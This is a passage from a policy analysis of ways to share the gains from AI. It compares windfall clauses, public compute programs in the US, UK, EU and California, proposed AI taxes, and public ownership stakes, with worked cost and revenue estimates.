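Tying the brackets to world output keeps them from becoming outdated the way the fixed dollar thresholds in states' data center tax exemptions did. It doesn't make a firm's profits easier to predict, and they may be as hard to predict as the cost of those exemptions. O'Keefe and colleagues chose 2060 for their example when AI was advancing much more slowly. If a clause's threshold is too high, the failure is easy to miss because the firm complies even when it pays nothing.

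A windfall clause is easier to measure than tax exemptions or confidential electricity contracts. A clause based on total profits would use the audited accounts that listed companies must publish. This advantage disappears if the clause covers only AI profits, or if the firm is private and does not publish its accounts.

Construction spending would reduce and delay the payments, however, because accountants subtract the cost of a data center from profits over the years it operates. Suppose a firm would earn $500 billion a year before the cost of chips, but buys $200 billion of chips every year, and each chip lasts five years. In the first year the chips reduce its profit by $40 billion, and it owes $3.4 billion instead of $3.8 billion. By the fifth year they reduce its profit by $200 billion, and it owes $1.8 billion.

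O'Keefe and colleagues worried that firms might buy equipment they did not need to keep their profits low. At a rate of 1 percent, a firm would spend a dollar to save a cent. Even at 50 percent, it would lose money unless the equipment was worth at least half its price. The more likely problem is that a firm that keeps building because it expects demand to rise can postpone large payments for years without trying to avoid them.

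Windfall clauses differ from data center deals in who bears the risk and who can benefit. When a data center deal goes wrong, people who never agreed to it may have to pay for an idle power plant. If a windfall clause fails, they lose a possible gain but owe nothing, so a weak clause does less damage than a weak electricity contract, unless governments rely on it and decide not to tax. Loudoun's tax revenue stays in Loudoun, and a national tax on AI profits would mostly benefit the country that collected it. A distributor of windfall money could send it to countries that have no AI companies to tax and no data centers to bargain over.

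## Public compute

In a public compute program, a government pays for or arranges AI computing capacity and provides it, usually free, to researchers, public bodies and small firms. This shares a resource that already exists, whereas a windfall clause would share profits that AI firms may earn one day.

### Four ways to provide it

A government can own a supercomputer. The UK paid for Isambard-AI, at the University of Bristol, and decides who may use it. Nobody else can withdraw that capacity, but the government needs a site, power and staff, and the chips lose value every year.

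A government can also buy time on someone else's computers, often as cloud credits. The UK program has included a call for cloud access since July 2026, according to the change log of the government's *AI Research Resource* (2026) page. The cloud company has to keep the chips up to date, but the public is left with no computers when the credits run out.

Companies can donate capacity. For the US program, Nvidia promised $24 million worth of time on its cloud and Microsoft promised $20 million in credits. Donations cost taxpayers almost nothing, but the donor sets the amount, the conditions and the end date.

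Finally, a government can ask for part of a private data center's capacity in return for a permit, a power connection or a tax break. Of the four options, this is the most similar to the data center deals that states and counties already make, and it has the least evidence behind it.

### The programs as they stand

The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) started as a pilot in January 2024 under the US National Science Foundation (NSF). NSF reports that the pilot has since supported over 800 research projects. NAIRR gives researchers time on supercomputers that federal agencies already fund and access to services that companies donate. In September 2026 NSF awarded $35 million over five years for a center to run NAIRR, according to Bruch (2026). The center will operate the portal, coordinate providers and train users, so the award pays more for organization than for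 chips. A separate NSF program will spend $100 million on regional hubs that expand access to computing.

*Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026) explains that applicants to NAIRR write a proposal of under three pages. At least two reviewers read it, and a committee with a member from every provider matches approved projects to machines. Users must work in the US, finish within 12 months and publish their results openly. The program's funding is not secure. NSF had $8.75 billion this year. For next year, a House subcommittee proposed $7 billion and the president asked for $4 billion, according to FABBS's *House Subcommittee Advances FY27 Budget for NSF* (2026).

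California's CalCompute is still a plan. California Legislature's *CA SB53*, the 2025 law that created it, requires a consortium to design a public cloud and report by January 1, 2027. The state would own the cloud, ideally within the University of California. But the consortium starts work only if the legislature sets money aside, according to the advocacy site California Compute. A separate nonprofit, also named CalCompute, has been raising donations to write a framework report, according to Manifund's *CalCompute framework report research funding*. New York has gone further with Empire AI, a $400 million consortium of universities.

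The UK's AI Research Resource (AIRR) began with £250 million for two machines, Isambard-AI and the University of Cambridge's Dawn, according to Salmon (2026), in *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs*. The government has pledged over £1 billion more to make AIRR 20 times larger by 2030. British researchers, start-ups and other small firms use it free. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the national research funder, rations time in GPU-hours (one AI chip running for one hour). Beginners can get up to 10,000, according to UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers*, and large science projects can get up to a million. A middle route offered 2 million hours in one round, in awards of 50,000 to 150,000, enough for 13 to 40 projects. Its assessors sorted proposals into three tiers, funded the top tier first and could draw lots among the middle one, according to Startup Mag.

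Demand far exceeds these amounts. In three months, over 200 applicants asked the UK government's start-up fund for more than 67 million GPU-hours, according to Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026). Isambard-AI has about 5,400 chips, which could supply 48 million GPU-hours a year if they all ran nonstop. Because the compute is free, applicants have no reason to ask for less, so the figure overstates what they would pay for.

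The EU already has 19 "AI factories," which give small firms free support alongside its public supercomputers. It now wants up to seven much larger "gigafactories," which private consortia will build and run. Under *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (Council of the European Union, 2026), the EU contributes up to 17 percent of the cost of the computing equipment, or buys access time of the same value, and member states at least match it. The consortium pays the rest and all the running costs. Each public funder gets computing time in proportion to what it paid, for at least five years. Public bodies and small firms doing innovation work can use the EU's share for free.

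The public funding is less certain than the headline figure of €10 billion suggests. CDE Almería's *EU launches AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe’s computing capacity* lists EU grants totaling €1 billion for the first phase and €4 billion for the second. Only the first billion is firm, because member states have not agreed on the next EU budget, according to Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026). Bids for the three larger sites closed on December 3, 2026. The deadline for the four smaller ones is now February 4, 2027, because some governments needed longer to approve their share, according to *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) from EuroHPC JU, the EU's joint supercomputing body. None of the sites is likely to open before 2028.

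| Program | Public money | Who gets time | How it is rationed |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAIRR (US) | $35m over five years for the center, plus existing federal machines | US-based researchers and teachers | Monthly peer review, then matching |
| CalCompute (California) | Depends on the legislature | Undecided | Undecided |
| AIRR (UK) | £250m so far, over £1bn pledged | Researchers, start-ups, small firms | Peer review by size of request, with a partial lottery in one route |
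| Gigafactories (EU) | Up to €10bn, of which €1bn of EU money is firm | Public bodies, funded research, small firms | EU and national shares, in proportion to payment |

### Compared with one company

Analysts often count AI capacity in units of Nvidia's H100, the industry's standard chip in 2024. *The NAIRR Pilot*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, estimated that NAIRR had the equivalent of about 5,000 H100s in the spring of that year. Meta had said it would buy 350,000 by the end of the year, 70 times as many. Nearly nine-tenths of NAIRR's capacity was in one aging supercomputer, Summit, which was due to close that October. Without Summit, NAIRR had the equivalent of about 625 H100s.

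The federal machines that Dahan and colleagues listed in January 2026 have 1,360 chips of the H100 generation, plus older chips equivalent to a few hundred more. NAIRR had therefore replaced only part of what it lost with Summit, while companies were building far larger data centers. Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana is planned for 5 gigawatts. If an H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and the cooling, the campus could run about 3.5 million of them. Its capacity would be greater than that because it will use newer chips that do more with the same power.

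| Capacity | Chips | Status |
|---|---|---|
| NAIRR, federal machines | 1,360 H100-class, plus older chips | Running in January 2026, shared with other research |
| Isambard-AI | About 5,400 H100-class | Running |
| CalCompute | None | No machine yet |
| Public share of EU gigafactories | At most about 200,000, newer than the H100 | Planned |
| Meta, H100s alone | 350,000 | Planned for the end of 2024 |
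| Meta's Hyperion campus | About 3.5 million H100-equivalents | Under construction |

The EU figure is about a third of the 600,000 chips that the seven sites must have in total. If the sites cost €30 billion, that is €50,000 per chip, including the building. At that price, the €2 billion that the EU and member states would provide in the first phase would pay for about 40,000 chips. That would still be a very large increase in what European researchers can use, but it would not match a leading American company, which will have advanced further by 2028.

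### What $1 billion buys

A government that spends $1 billion on a machine at $50,000 per chip, close to the EU's figure, gets 20,000 chips. If they are busy 80 percent of the time, they provide 140 million GPU-hours a year, or 700 million over five years, so the purchase price works out to about $1.43 per GPU-hour. A machine that size might draw 40 megawatts (MW). At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity adds $28 million a year, or 20 cents per GPU-hour. Staff cost extra. A government that can rent equivalent chips for less than about $1.60 an hour should probably rent them.

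Accountants would write off a fifth of the machine's price every year, but its computing may lose value faster. If new chips cut the price of a given calculation by 30 percent a year, an hour on the machine is worth 34 percent of its original value after three years and 17 percent after five. The first two years then account for 61 percent of the value of the computing it does over five years. If a late substation leaves the chips in a warehouse for a year before they run for five, the government loses 30 percent of the value of the computing it paid for.

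At the same rate of price decline, spending $200 million a year for five years provides about 7 percent more computing over the period than spending $1 billion at the start, and more than twice the capacity in the fifth year. The drawbacks are a small machine at the beginning and a budget that the legislature has to approve five times. The UK has benefited from buying later. It spent £36 million to make Cambridge's machine six times more powerful, according to Wired-Gov, far less than the £250 million first stage.

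The EU regulation partly protects the public against aging chips. The public gets access for longer if the consortium substantially upgrades the equipment. If the EU hands over its share of the equipment, it receives the remaining value as extra computing time. That value will be small after five years, so the longer access is worth more.

### Access, independence and bargaining power

The argument that public compute widens access is the easiest to support. A university lab cannot buy thousands of chips, and companies have little reason to fund work that may never make money. CSET concluded that NAIRR was a significant first step for organizations with few resources, though its computing power was still a fraction of what companies were using to train large models. Critics are right that a program this small cannot produce a leading AI model, but much useful research does not need one. The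 largest British award, a million GPU-hours, is enough to run 114 chips for a year, which is plenty for testing models, studying how they work or training specialized ones for medicine and physics.

Free chips don't guarantee independent research, because whoever supplies them may have an interest in the results. NAIRR lets applicants who want only government machines stay hidden from its private partners, but researchers who use donated services depend on the donor's terms. NSF lists Anthropic's offer as access to its Claude model for ten researchers working on climate change, and OpenAI's as up to $1 million in credits for research on safety, evaluations and social effects. Donated services can also become unavailable. Texas Tech University's *Requesting Resources via the NAIRR Pilot* (2025) listed Amazon's, Google's and Nvidia's clouds as "on pause" by September 2025, and they still were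 in January, though the companies may simply have delivered what they promised. Nvidia's $24 million was over two-fifths of the roughly $57 million in donations with a stated dollar value.

Public machines also solve only part of the problem. Someone who wants to check a leading company's model needs access to the model, which public hardware does not provide.

Supporters also hope public compute will give governments bargaining power. California Compute argues that Amazon, Google and Microsoft control two-thirds of the global cloud market, so a public alternative would reduce dependence on them. This argument is weak at the present scale, because a company does not change its prices for a competitor with a few thousand chips. The EU's plan would give governments more bargaining power, because the public would be the gigafactories' "anchor customer" and would commit money early enough to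 influence what the consortia build.

But the EU would still depend on American chips. Foo reported in *EU aims for seven AI gigafactories with €10 billion plan* that the European Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to supply the sites. In *Ensuring European Sovereignty in the AI Gigafactory Selection Process* (2026), a letter on behalf of over 3,000 European AI companies, the European AI Forum supported the aim of not depending solely on foreign technology. Public buyers can reduce the dependence a little. The regulation lets EuroHPC JU negotiate framework contracts for processors on behalf of all the sites, and NAIRR gives researchers time on less common hardware from Cerebras, Groq and SambaNova, which brings smaller suppliers users they might not otherwise find.

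Vendors capture much of the value of public compute. Most of the price of an AI machine goes to the companies that make the chips and servers, and donated credits teach students to use the donor's software. Other equipment purchases also enrich manufacturers, so this alone is no reason to reject public compute. But it means that public compute shares the use of AI infrastructure, not the profits. Few people benefit directly. Most households in Virginia or Louisiana, whose bills and taxes may be paying for private data centers, will never apply for GPU time. They gain only if the research helps them years later, or if a start-up that received free time creates jobs nearby.

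### Power for a public machine

A public machine draws power from the same grid as a private one. Isambard-AI is small enough to connect like an ordinary large customer. The 40 MW machine in the example would exceed the 25 MW threshold for Dominion's new rate class in Virginia, so Dominion would treat it much like a commercial data center. The state would sign a 14-year contract, post $60 million in collateral, or $18 million with the best credit rating, and owe minimum payments whether or not it used the power.

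That contract outlasts the chips, so the government would have to buy three sets to use the connection for all 14 years. If the legislature paid for only the first set, taxpayers would owe nine years of minimum charges for an empty building. A commission could exempt public machines from these terms, but then other ratepayers would carry the risk instead of taxpayers. Like a private data center, a public machine can raise or lower household bills. Its owner normally pays no property tax, so a county that hosts it gets less tax revenue than Loudoun gets from Amazon.

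According to EuroHPC JU's guidance for member states, public money in an EU gigafactory can pay for chips, networking, racks and dedicated cooling, but not for the building or general site utilities, so the consortium has to arrange the site's power supply. The consortium may not have to pay for every new line the site needs, because national rules decide which grid upgrades an operator may charge to all customers. Ireland, one of the 18 countries taking part in the purchase, would require a new site there to provide enough generation or storage to match its demand. Other countries may leave more of the cost with ratepayers, and the €10 billion would not include that subsidy.

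### Compute instead of tax

States already give data centers tax breaks, so they could ask for computing time in return. A company that buys $10 billion of servers for a data center in Loudoun County saves $600 million through the sales-tax exemption. At $50,000 per chip, that is worth 12,000 chips, nearly nine times the number of H100-class chips on NAIRR's list. Even the 1 percent tax that JLARC suggested would be worth 2,000 chips.

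A company that would leave a state over a $600 million tax would probably also leave over a demand for $600 million of chips. Taking computing time instead of tax works best when the time costs the company less than it is worth to the state. Data centers have hours when their chips are not fully busy, and researchers can often wait until the weekend, so the company could give away time it would not have sold, which it would prefer to paying cash. The state would get the least convenient hours unless the contract said otherwise.

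Studies in Georgia and Ohio suggest that most data centers would have come even without a tax break. In those cases, the state is better off collecting the tax, because it could use the cash to buy computing time from any supplier or spend it on something else. Local governments have more reason to object to trading tax revenue for computing time, because they need cash for expenses such as teachers' pay. About $170 million of Loudoun's $600 million would have gone to the county and the region.

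The wording of a compute promise would matter as much as the wording of an electricity contract. Credits worth $100 million would give researchers 33 million hours at a list price of $3 an hour, but 61 million at the $1.63 an hour it costs to run the machine in the example. A fixed number of hours is safer than a sum in dollars, and a fixed share of the site's capacity is safer still, because it grows when the company installs better chips.

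The closest model among the four programs is the EU's gigafactories, where the public gets a defined share of a private site. Every January, the operator must send an audit report on the use of the EU's computing time, and the EU's Court of Justice settles disputes. But the EU and its member states pay cash for their share, so the gigafactories show how to write such a contract, but not that a company would accept one in exchange for a tax break. The American agreements in Lancaster and St. Louis provide for money but not computing time.

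Asking for compute in return for discounted power would be a worse deal for the public. In the earlier example of a special contract, the discount cost each household $100 a year. If the company gave a university free chips in exchange, households would pay for the computing through their electricity bills, including those that can barely pay them, and no legislature would have voted on the expense. Compute is also a poor thing to ask for in exchange for a local permit, because time on a supercomputer does little for neighbors kept awake by the data center.

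## Taxes, public funds and ownership stakes

Companies can choose whether to sign a windfall clause or donate computing time, but they have to pay taxes. In 2026 members of the US Congress introduced bills to tax AI companies' revenue, their data centers' electricity and their shares. None has become law, and the current Congress ends in early January, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

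Part of the case for new taxes is that about three-quarters of federal revenue comes from taxes on labor (Ramzanali, 2026, *34 Ways to Tax AI*, Vanderbilt University). If AI replaces workers and the money that paid them goes to shareholders instead, tax revenue could fall while the economy grows.

The table compares three of the bills with two existing taxes. A token is a small piece of text, often part of a word, that an AI model reads or writes.

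| Measure | Base | Rate | Collector | Who gets the money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corporate income tax (law) | Taxable profits | 21% | Federal government | The federal budget |
| Virginia's data center tax (law) | Data centers' electricity | 1.1 cents per kWh | Virginia | The state budget |
| Rep. Andrea Salinas's bill | Electricity of data centers over 1 megawatt | 1 cent per kWh | Federal government | Public lands, housing, waste cleanup, infrastructure |
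| Rep. Greg Casar's bill | Value of tokens, or AI revenue | 2% or 3%, whichever yields more | Federal government | A public jobs program |
| Sen. Bernie Sanders's bill | Shares in AI businesses with over $200m of yearly sales | 50% | Federal government | People in the US |

### Taxes on profits

The corporate income tax has brought in little from AI so far. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI owe none because they aren't profitable, according to Ramzanali. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia are very profitable, but they received $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025. That figure comes from a think tank that favors higher corporate taxes, and it includes some tax the companies have only postponed.

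Bonus depreciation, one of the largest tax breaks, lets a company deduct the full price of equipment in the year it buys it. Suppose a company earns $300 billion a year before the cost of chips and buys $200 billion of chips every year. With the break, it pays tax on $100 billion every year. If it had to spread the deduction for each purchase evenly over five years, it would pay tax on $260 billion in the first year, falling to $100 billion by the fifth. The government would collect $84 billion more over the first four years, and would lose that money only when the company stopped buying chips.

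Senators Ron Wyden and Mark Warner want to end bonus depreciation for data centers, according to Leddy's *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*. The Tax Foundation, a think tank that favors simple and neutral taxes, replies that the government should treat all investment alike and tax the resulting profits.

The economics partly supports the Tax Foundation. If a company buys $100 of equipment and deducts it immediately, it saves $21 in tax. If it needs an 8 percent return to justify the investment and gets back $108 a year later, it pays $22.68 in tax. That is the original $21 plus 8 percent, so the government earns only a normal return on its contribution. If the company gets back $150, it pays $31.50, and the extra $8.82 is tax on the $42 above a normal return. A profits tax with immediate deductions therefore works as a tax on excess profits, which supports raising the 21 percent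 rate as much as it supports keeping the deduction.

Congress could also tax excess profits by setting a normal return and charging a high rate on anything above it, as it did during both world wars. The Tax Policy Center's *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That’s Already Here* argues that such a tax would not discourage people from using AI. Choosing the normal return is the hard part, because an investor who backs ten AI firms, nine of which fail, needs a very high return on the tenth. Taxing all of that return as a windfall would discourage similar investments.

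Much of the gain from AI so far has gone into higher share prices, which taxes on profits don't apply to. A founder whose stake rises by $10 billion owes no tax on the gain until they sell, and if they die first, their heirs owe no income tax on it. Raising the capital gains rate, as OpenAI has suggested for top earners, would not change that. Congress would have to tax gains as they build up or at death, which the Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy proposed in August.

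### Taxes on use, computing power and electricity

Casar's bill would tax companies on the value of their tokens or on their AI revenue. The rates start at 2 percent of token value and 3 percent of revenue when unemployment is 5 percent or lower, and rise with unemployment, according to Osmonbekov (2026), in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*. At the starting rates, a company with $10 billion of AI revenue would owe $300 million under the revenue measure. The token measure would yield more only if the company's tokens were worth over $15 billion, which might happen if the company gave AI away or bundled it with other products.

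Some companies run open-weight models, which anyone can download, so they have no AI supplier to tax. Under the bill described in *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026), such a company would pay the tax itself if it used the model to cut workforce costs. It will be hard to prove that a company did this, since few companies record why they didn't hire someone.

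Economists disagree about whether to tax AI use. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, favor a surcharge on tokens at the point of sale. The Tax Policy Center objects that businesses use AI to make other things, so the cost would spread through the economy. Sales taxes on servers have the same problem. Brookings' *Future tax policy*, by the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood, proposes taxing AI services that consumers buy but not AI that businesses use in production. (Korinek has an unpaid seat on an Anthropic advisory council.) This is the better design in principle, though a freelancer may use one subscription for both work and personal purposes.

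A tax on the computing power that companies use to train models discourages the training that improves the models. It also raises less money as training becomes more efficient.

Electricity is the easiest tax base to measure because every data center has a meter. Salinas expects her bill to raise $1.76 billion a year, which implies 176 terawatt-hours of taxed electricity, slightly less than Smith and colleagues estimate US data centers used in 2024. On their central estimate for 2030, the same tax would raise $6.5 billion. Wyden prefers to tax data center operators' gross receipts. He announced his proposals on October 23 in the Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026).

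### What each adult would get

If AI companies' taxable revenue reached $500 billion a year, a 3 percent federal tax would raise $15 billion, or about $56 for each of the roughly 270 million adults in the United States. Paying each adult $1,000 a year would take $270 billion. At the same tax rate, that would require $9 trillion in taxable revenue, equal to more than a quarter of US GDP.

| Source of money | Base | Yearly revenue | Per US adult |
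|---|---|---|---|
| 1 cent per kWh, today | 176 terawatt-hours | $1.76bn | $6.50 |
| 1 cent per kWh, 2030 | 649 terawatt-hours | $6.5bn | $24 |
| 3% of AI revenue | $500bn | $15bn | $56 |
| Ending the five companies' tax breaks | 2025 figures | $75bn | $280 |
| 20% of excess profits | $500bn | $100bn | $370 |

The last row is based on profits that do not exist yet. Of the sources available now, existing tax breaks are worth far more than any new electricity tax, although some of those breaks are unrelated to AI.

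### What the AI companies propose

An April 2026 OpenAI policy paper called for taxes on automated labor and a public wealth fund that would pay citizens dividends, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund* (2026). OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) describes the ideas as "intentionally early and exploratory."

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* ties its recommendations to the unemployment rate. At around 5 percent, it recommends letting more people have government-backed investment accounts and letting those accounts hold stakes in AI companies. At 10 percent, it recommends expanding unemployment insurance. It recommends new taxes, sovereign wealth funds and equity-sharing only if unemployment reaches unprecedented levels. Anthropic also promised $350 million for research and fellowships, or about $1.30 per US adult.

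A fund that waits for mass unemployment before buying shares would get far fewer for the same money, because AI would already have made its owners rich, and it would miss the gains from owning the shares as they rose. Wages could also fall without many people losing their jobs, and Anthropic acknowledges that governments would need to watch for this.

### The Alaska Permanent Fund

The usual model for a public AI fund is Alaska's. In 1976 Alaskans amended their constitution to save at least a quarter of the state's royalties from oil and other minerals. The legislature can spend the fund's earnings but not its principal. Schena (2026), in *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers*, puts the fund at $91 billion and notes that it has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982.

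At first a formula based on the fund's earnings set the dividend. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half the money for it, and the next year the state supreme court ruled that dividends need the legislature's approval every year, like any other spending. A 2018 law then limited withdrawals to about 5 percent of the fund's average value over several years, and those withdrawals now pay for schools and other services as well as dividends.

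Alaska's legislature argues every year over how to split the withdrawal from the state's Permanent Fund between dividends and public services. The state has no income tax or general sales tax, so a bigger dividend means either less for services or a new tax. The dividend was $3,284 in 2022, $1,312 in 2023, $1,702 in 2024 and $1,000 in 2025. Under the old formula, which is still in state law, the 2025 dividend would have been more than $3,500. A $1,000 dividend to roughly 650,000 people costs $650 million, about a sixth of the yearly withdrawal.

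Alaska shows that a public fund can last 50 years and pay every resident, but also that a legislature can cut the dividend whenever it needs the money for something else.

### How AI profits differ from oil

Alaska owns most of the oil it earns royalties on. It leases the right to drill and collects a share of the oil produced, whether or not the oil company makes a profit, and the company can't move the oil field to another state. Governments don't own AI in this way. An AI company can license its model to a foreign subsidiary and report much of its profit there, or it can lose its customers to a competitor abroad.

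The Hoover Institution makes a similar point about Norway, which built its fund from petroleum revenue, whereas Sanders would take shares from private owners. Sanders's Senate bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, describes AI as a public resource because it derives its value from "humanity's collective intelligence." That is a reasonable argument about fairness, but it doesn't give the government the legal claim that Alaska has. The argument also applies to writers and programmers in every country, but the bill would pay only people in the United States.

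The data center is the part of the AI business most like an oil field. The building and its grid connection can't move, and a meter records its electricity use, much as a gauge records barrels of oil. A tax on that electricity is therefore the closest AI equivalent of Alaska's oil royalty, though at 1 cent per kWh it is very small.

### Ownership stakes

Sanders's bill would make each large AI company issue new shares to the Treasury until the government held half. Someone who owned 10 percent would then own 5 percent. A company with other businesses would first have to split off its AI business, and only that part would owe this tax. The bill has the same difficulty as a windfall clause on AI profits alone, because the AI business's value would depend on its contracts with the company's other businesses.

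Sanders estimates that the fund would hold $7 trillion in shares and pay out 5 percent of its value a year (McNeal 2026, *US senator thinks AI companies should be paying you thousands*). That is $350 billion, or about $1,000 a year for each person, including children. But the bill protects the fund from having to sell shares, and Sanders told reporters that the money would come from shareholder dividends. To fund the payments this way, the companies would have to pay out $700 billion a year, because private shareholders would own the other half of the shares and receive the same dividends. That is more than five times Apple's pre-tax profit. If the companies paid dividends of 1 percent of their value, each person would get about $200 a year.

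The tax would also apply again whenever a company issues shares. If a start-up sold 100 new shares to investors, it would have to give the Treasury another 100. New investors would get half as much of the company for their money, which is a serious problem for unprofitable firms that depend on raising capital. Congress would set the payments each year, as Alaska's legislature does, so the $1,000 would be no safer than Alaska's dividend.

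The fund's second purpose is to give the public control over AI companies. A seven-member commission would vote the shares and appoint directors, who could put workers' welfare or public safety ahead of profit. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) quotes Sanders as wanting the public to have "the ability to stand up and say no." The two purposes conflict because the dividend would shrink each time the directors stopped something profitable. A fund without votes would avoid this, but the government would still profit from companies it regulates.

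The bill might not survive in court either. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) says companies or their shareholders may challenge its constitutionality. LPE Project's *What a Tax on AI Can Teach the Left* defends a tax paid in stock by citing a 1929 case in which the Supreme Court let Maryland collect a tax in oyster shells. That precedent supports collecting a tax in something other than money, but it doesn't settle whether taking half a company and a say in running it is still a tax.

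Governments can also acquire stakes by agreement. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*, the US government now owns 10 percent of the chipmaker Intel, a stake it bought with leftover grant money, and has announced about 30 such deals. Any gain on those shares belongs to the government, and households benefit only if Congress passes it on.

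OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has reportedly suggested that leading AI companies give US public funds 5 percent of their equity (Moon (2026), *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, citing the *Financial Times*). At the valuations Sanders uses, those stakes would be worth a tenth of the Sanders fund, or about $100 a year per person at the same payout rate. Asked in the fall about stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, President Trump said "I might" (Stan (2026), *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*).

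Shares have an advantage over a profits tax because they give the government a claim on a company's worldwide profits, wherever it reports them, and can gain value while the company is still losing money.

### Lessons from the states' tax breaks

States already taxed AI infrastructure through the sales tax on servers, but most waived it to win data center projects. Some began to withdraw these concessions in 2026. States could also waive a new tax on AI to win projects.

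A federal tax would remove one reason for this, because a company can't avoid it by moving from Virginia to Ohio. States could still compete through their own taxes unless Congress penalized those that offered exemptions. Pressure for concessions would also continue in Washington, as bonus depreciation shows. Companies and their allies argue there that the competition is with other countries.

Leddy quotes the Tax Foundation as warning that Wyden's and Warner's plans could drive data centers overseas. Scott Lincicome of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, worries about the effect of blocking data centers, but also predicts that companies will build "without all the subsidies." At the rates in Salinas's bill, the risk of companies moving overseas looks small. Meta's 5-gigawatt campus in Louisiana would owe about $440 million a year if it ran around the clock, less than 1 percent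 of its budget of over $50 billion. A company that left the country to avoid the tax would need to find 5 gigawatts somewhere else. A much higher tax, or one on revenue, would be a stronger reason to leave.

Any federal concession would also be hard to withdraw, as the states' exemptions have been, because companies would plan around it.

### People in other countries

Almost none of this money would leave the United States. Sanders's fund would pay people in the country, Casar's grants would go to American states, cities and nonprofits, and Anthropic describes its framework as focused on the US. If the Sanders fund paid out $350 billion a year, split among all 8.2 billion people in the world, each would get about $43. That is far less than $1,000, but it would matter much more to someone living on $2 a day. A windfall clause could send money abroad, but only if companies volunteer.

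If a company passes Virginia's electricity tax on to its customers, people outside the United States may pay part of it. For example, a customer in Kenya whose questions go to a Virginia data center would help fund Virginia's budget.

Other governments could tax AI where people use it. A token tax at the point of sale would let Kenya collect revenue on AI that Kenyans buy, even though the company and its servers are elsewhere. Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* reports that several governments are looking for a workable tax. Any country that acts alone risks American retaliation. Canada dropped its tax on digital services in 2025 to restart trade talks with the United States.

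Governments that acted together would be harder to punish individually, and a common tax rate would leave companies less to gain by moving. The closest precedent is the global minimum tax of 15 percent on large companies' profits, which more than 130 countries agreed to in 2021. In January 2026 they agreed to exempt American companies from its main rules, and most of the companies that an AI tax would need to reach are American.

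A government with savings can buy shares. Norway's oil fund, which Prospect puts at well over $2 trillion, already owns part of Nvidia, Microsoft and most other large listed companies, so Norwegians gain when AI profits rise. Britain has started a £500 million fund to invest in its own AI start-ups. Countries with neither savings nor AI companies can't do either, and for them a tax on AI customers within their borders is the only route here that doesn't depend on another government's generosity.
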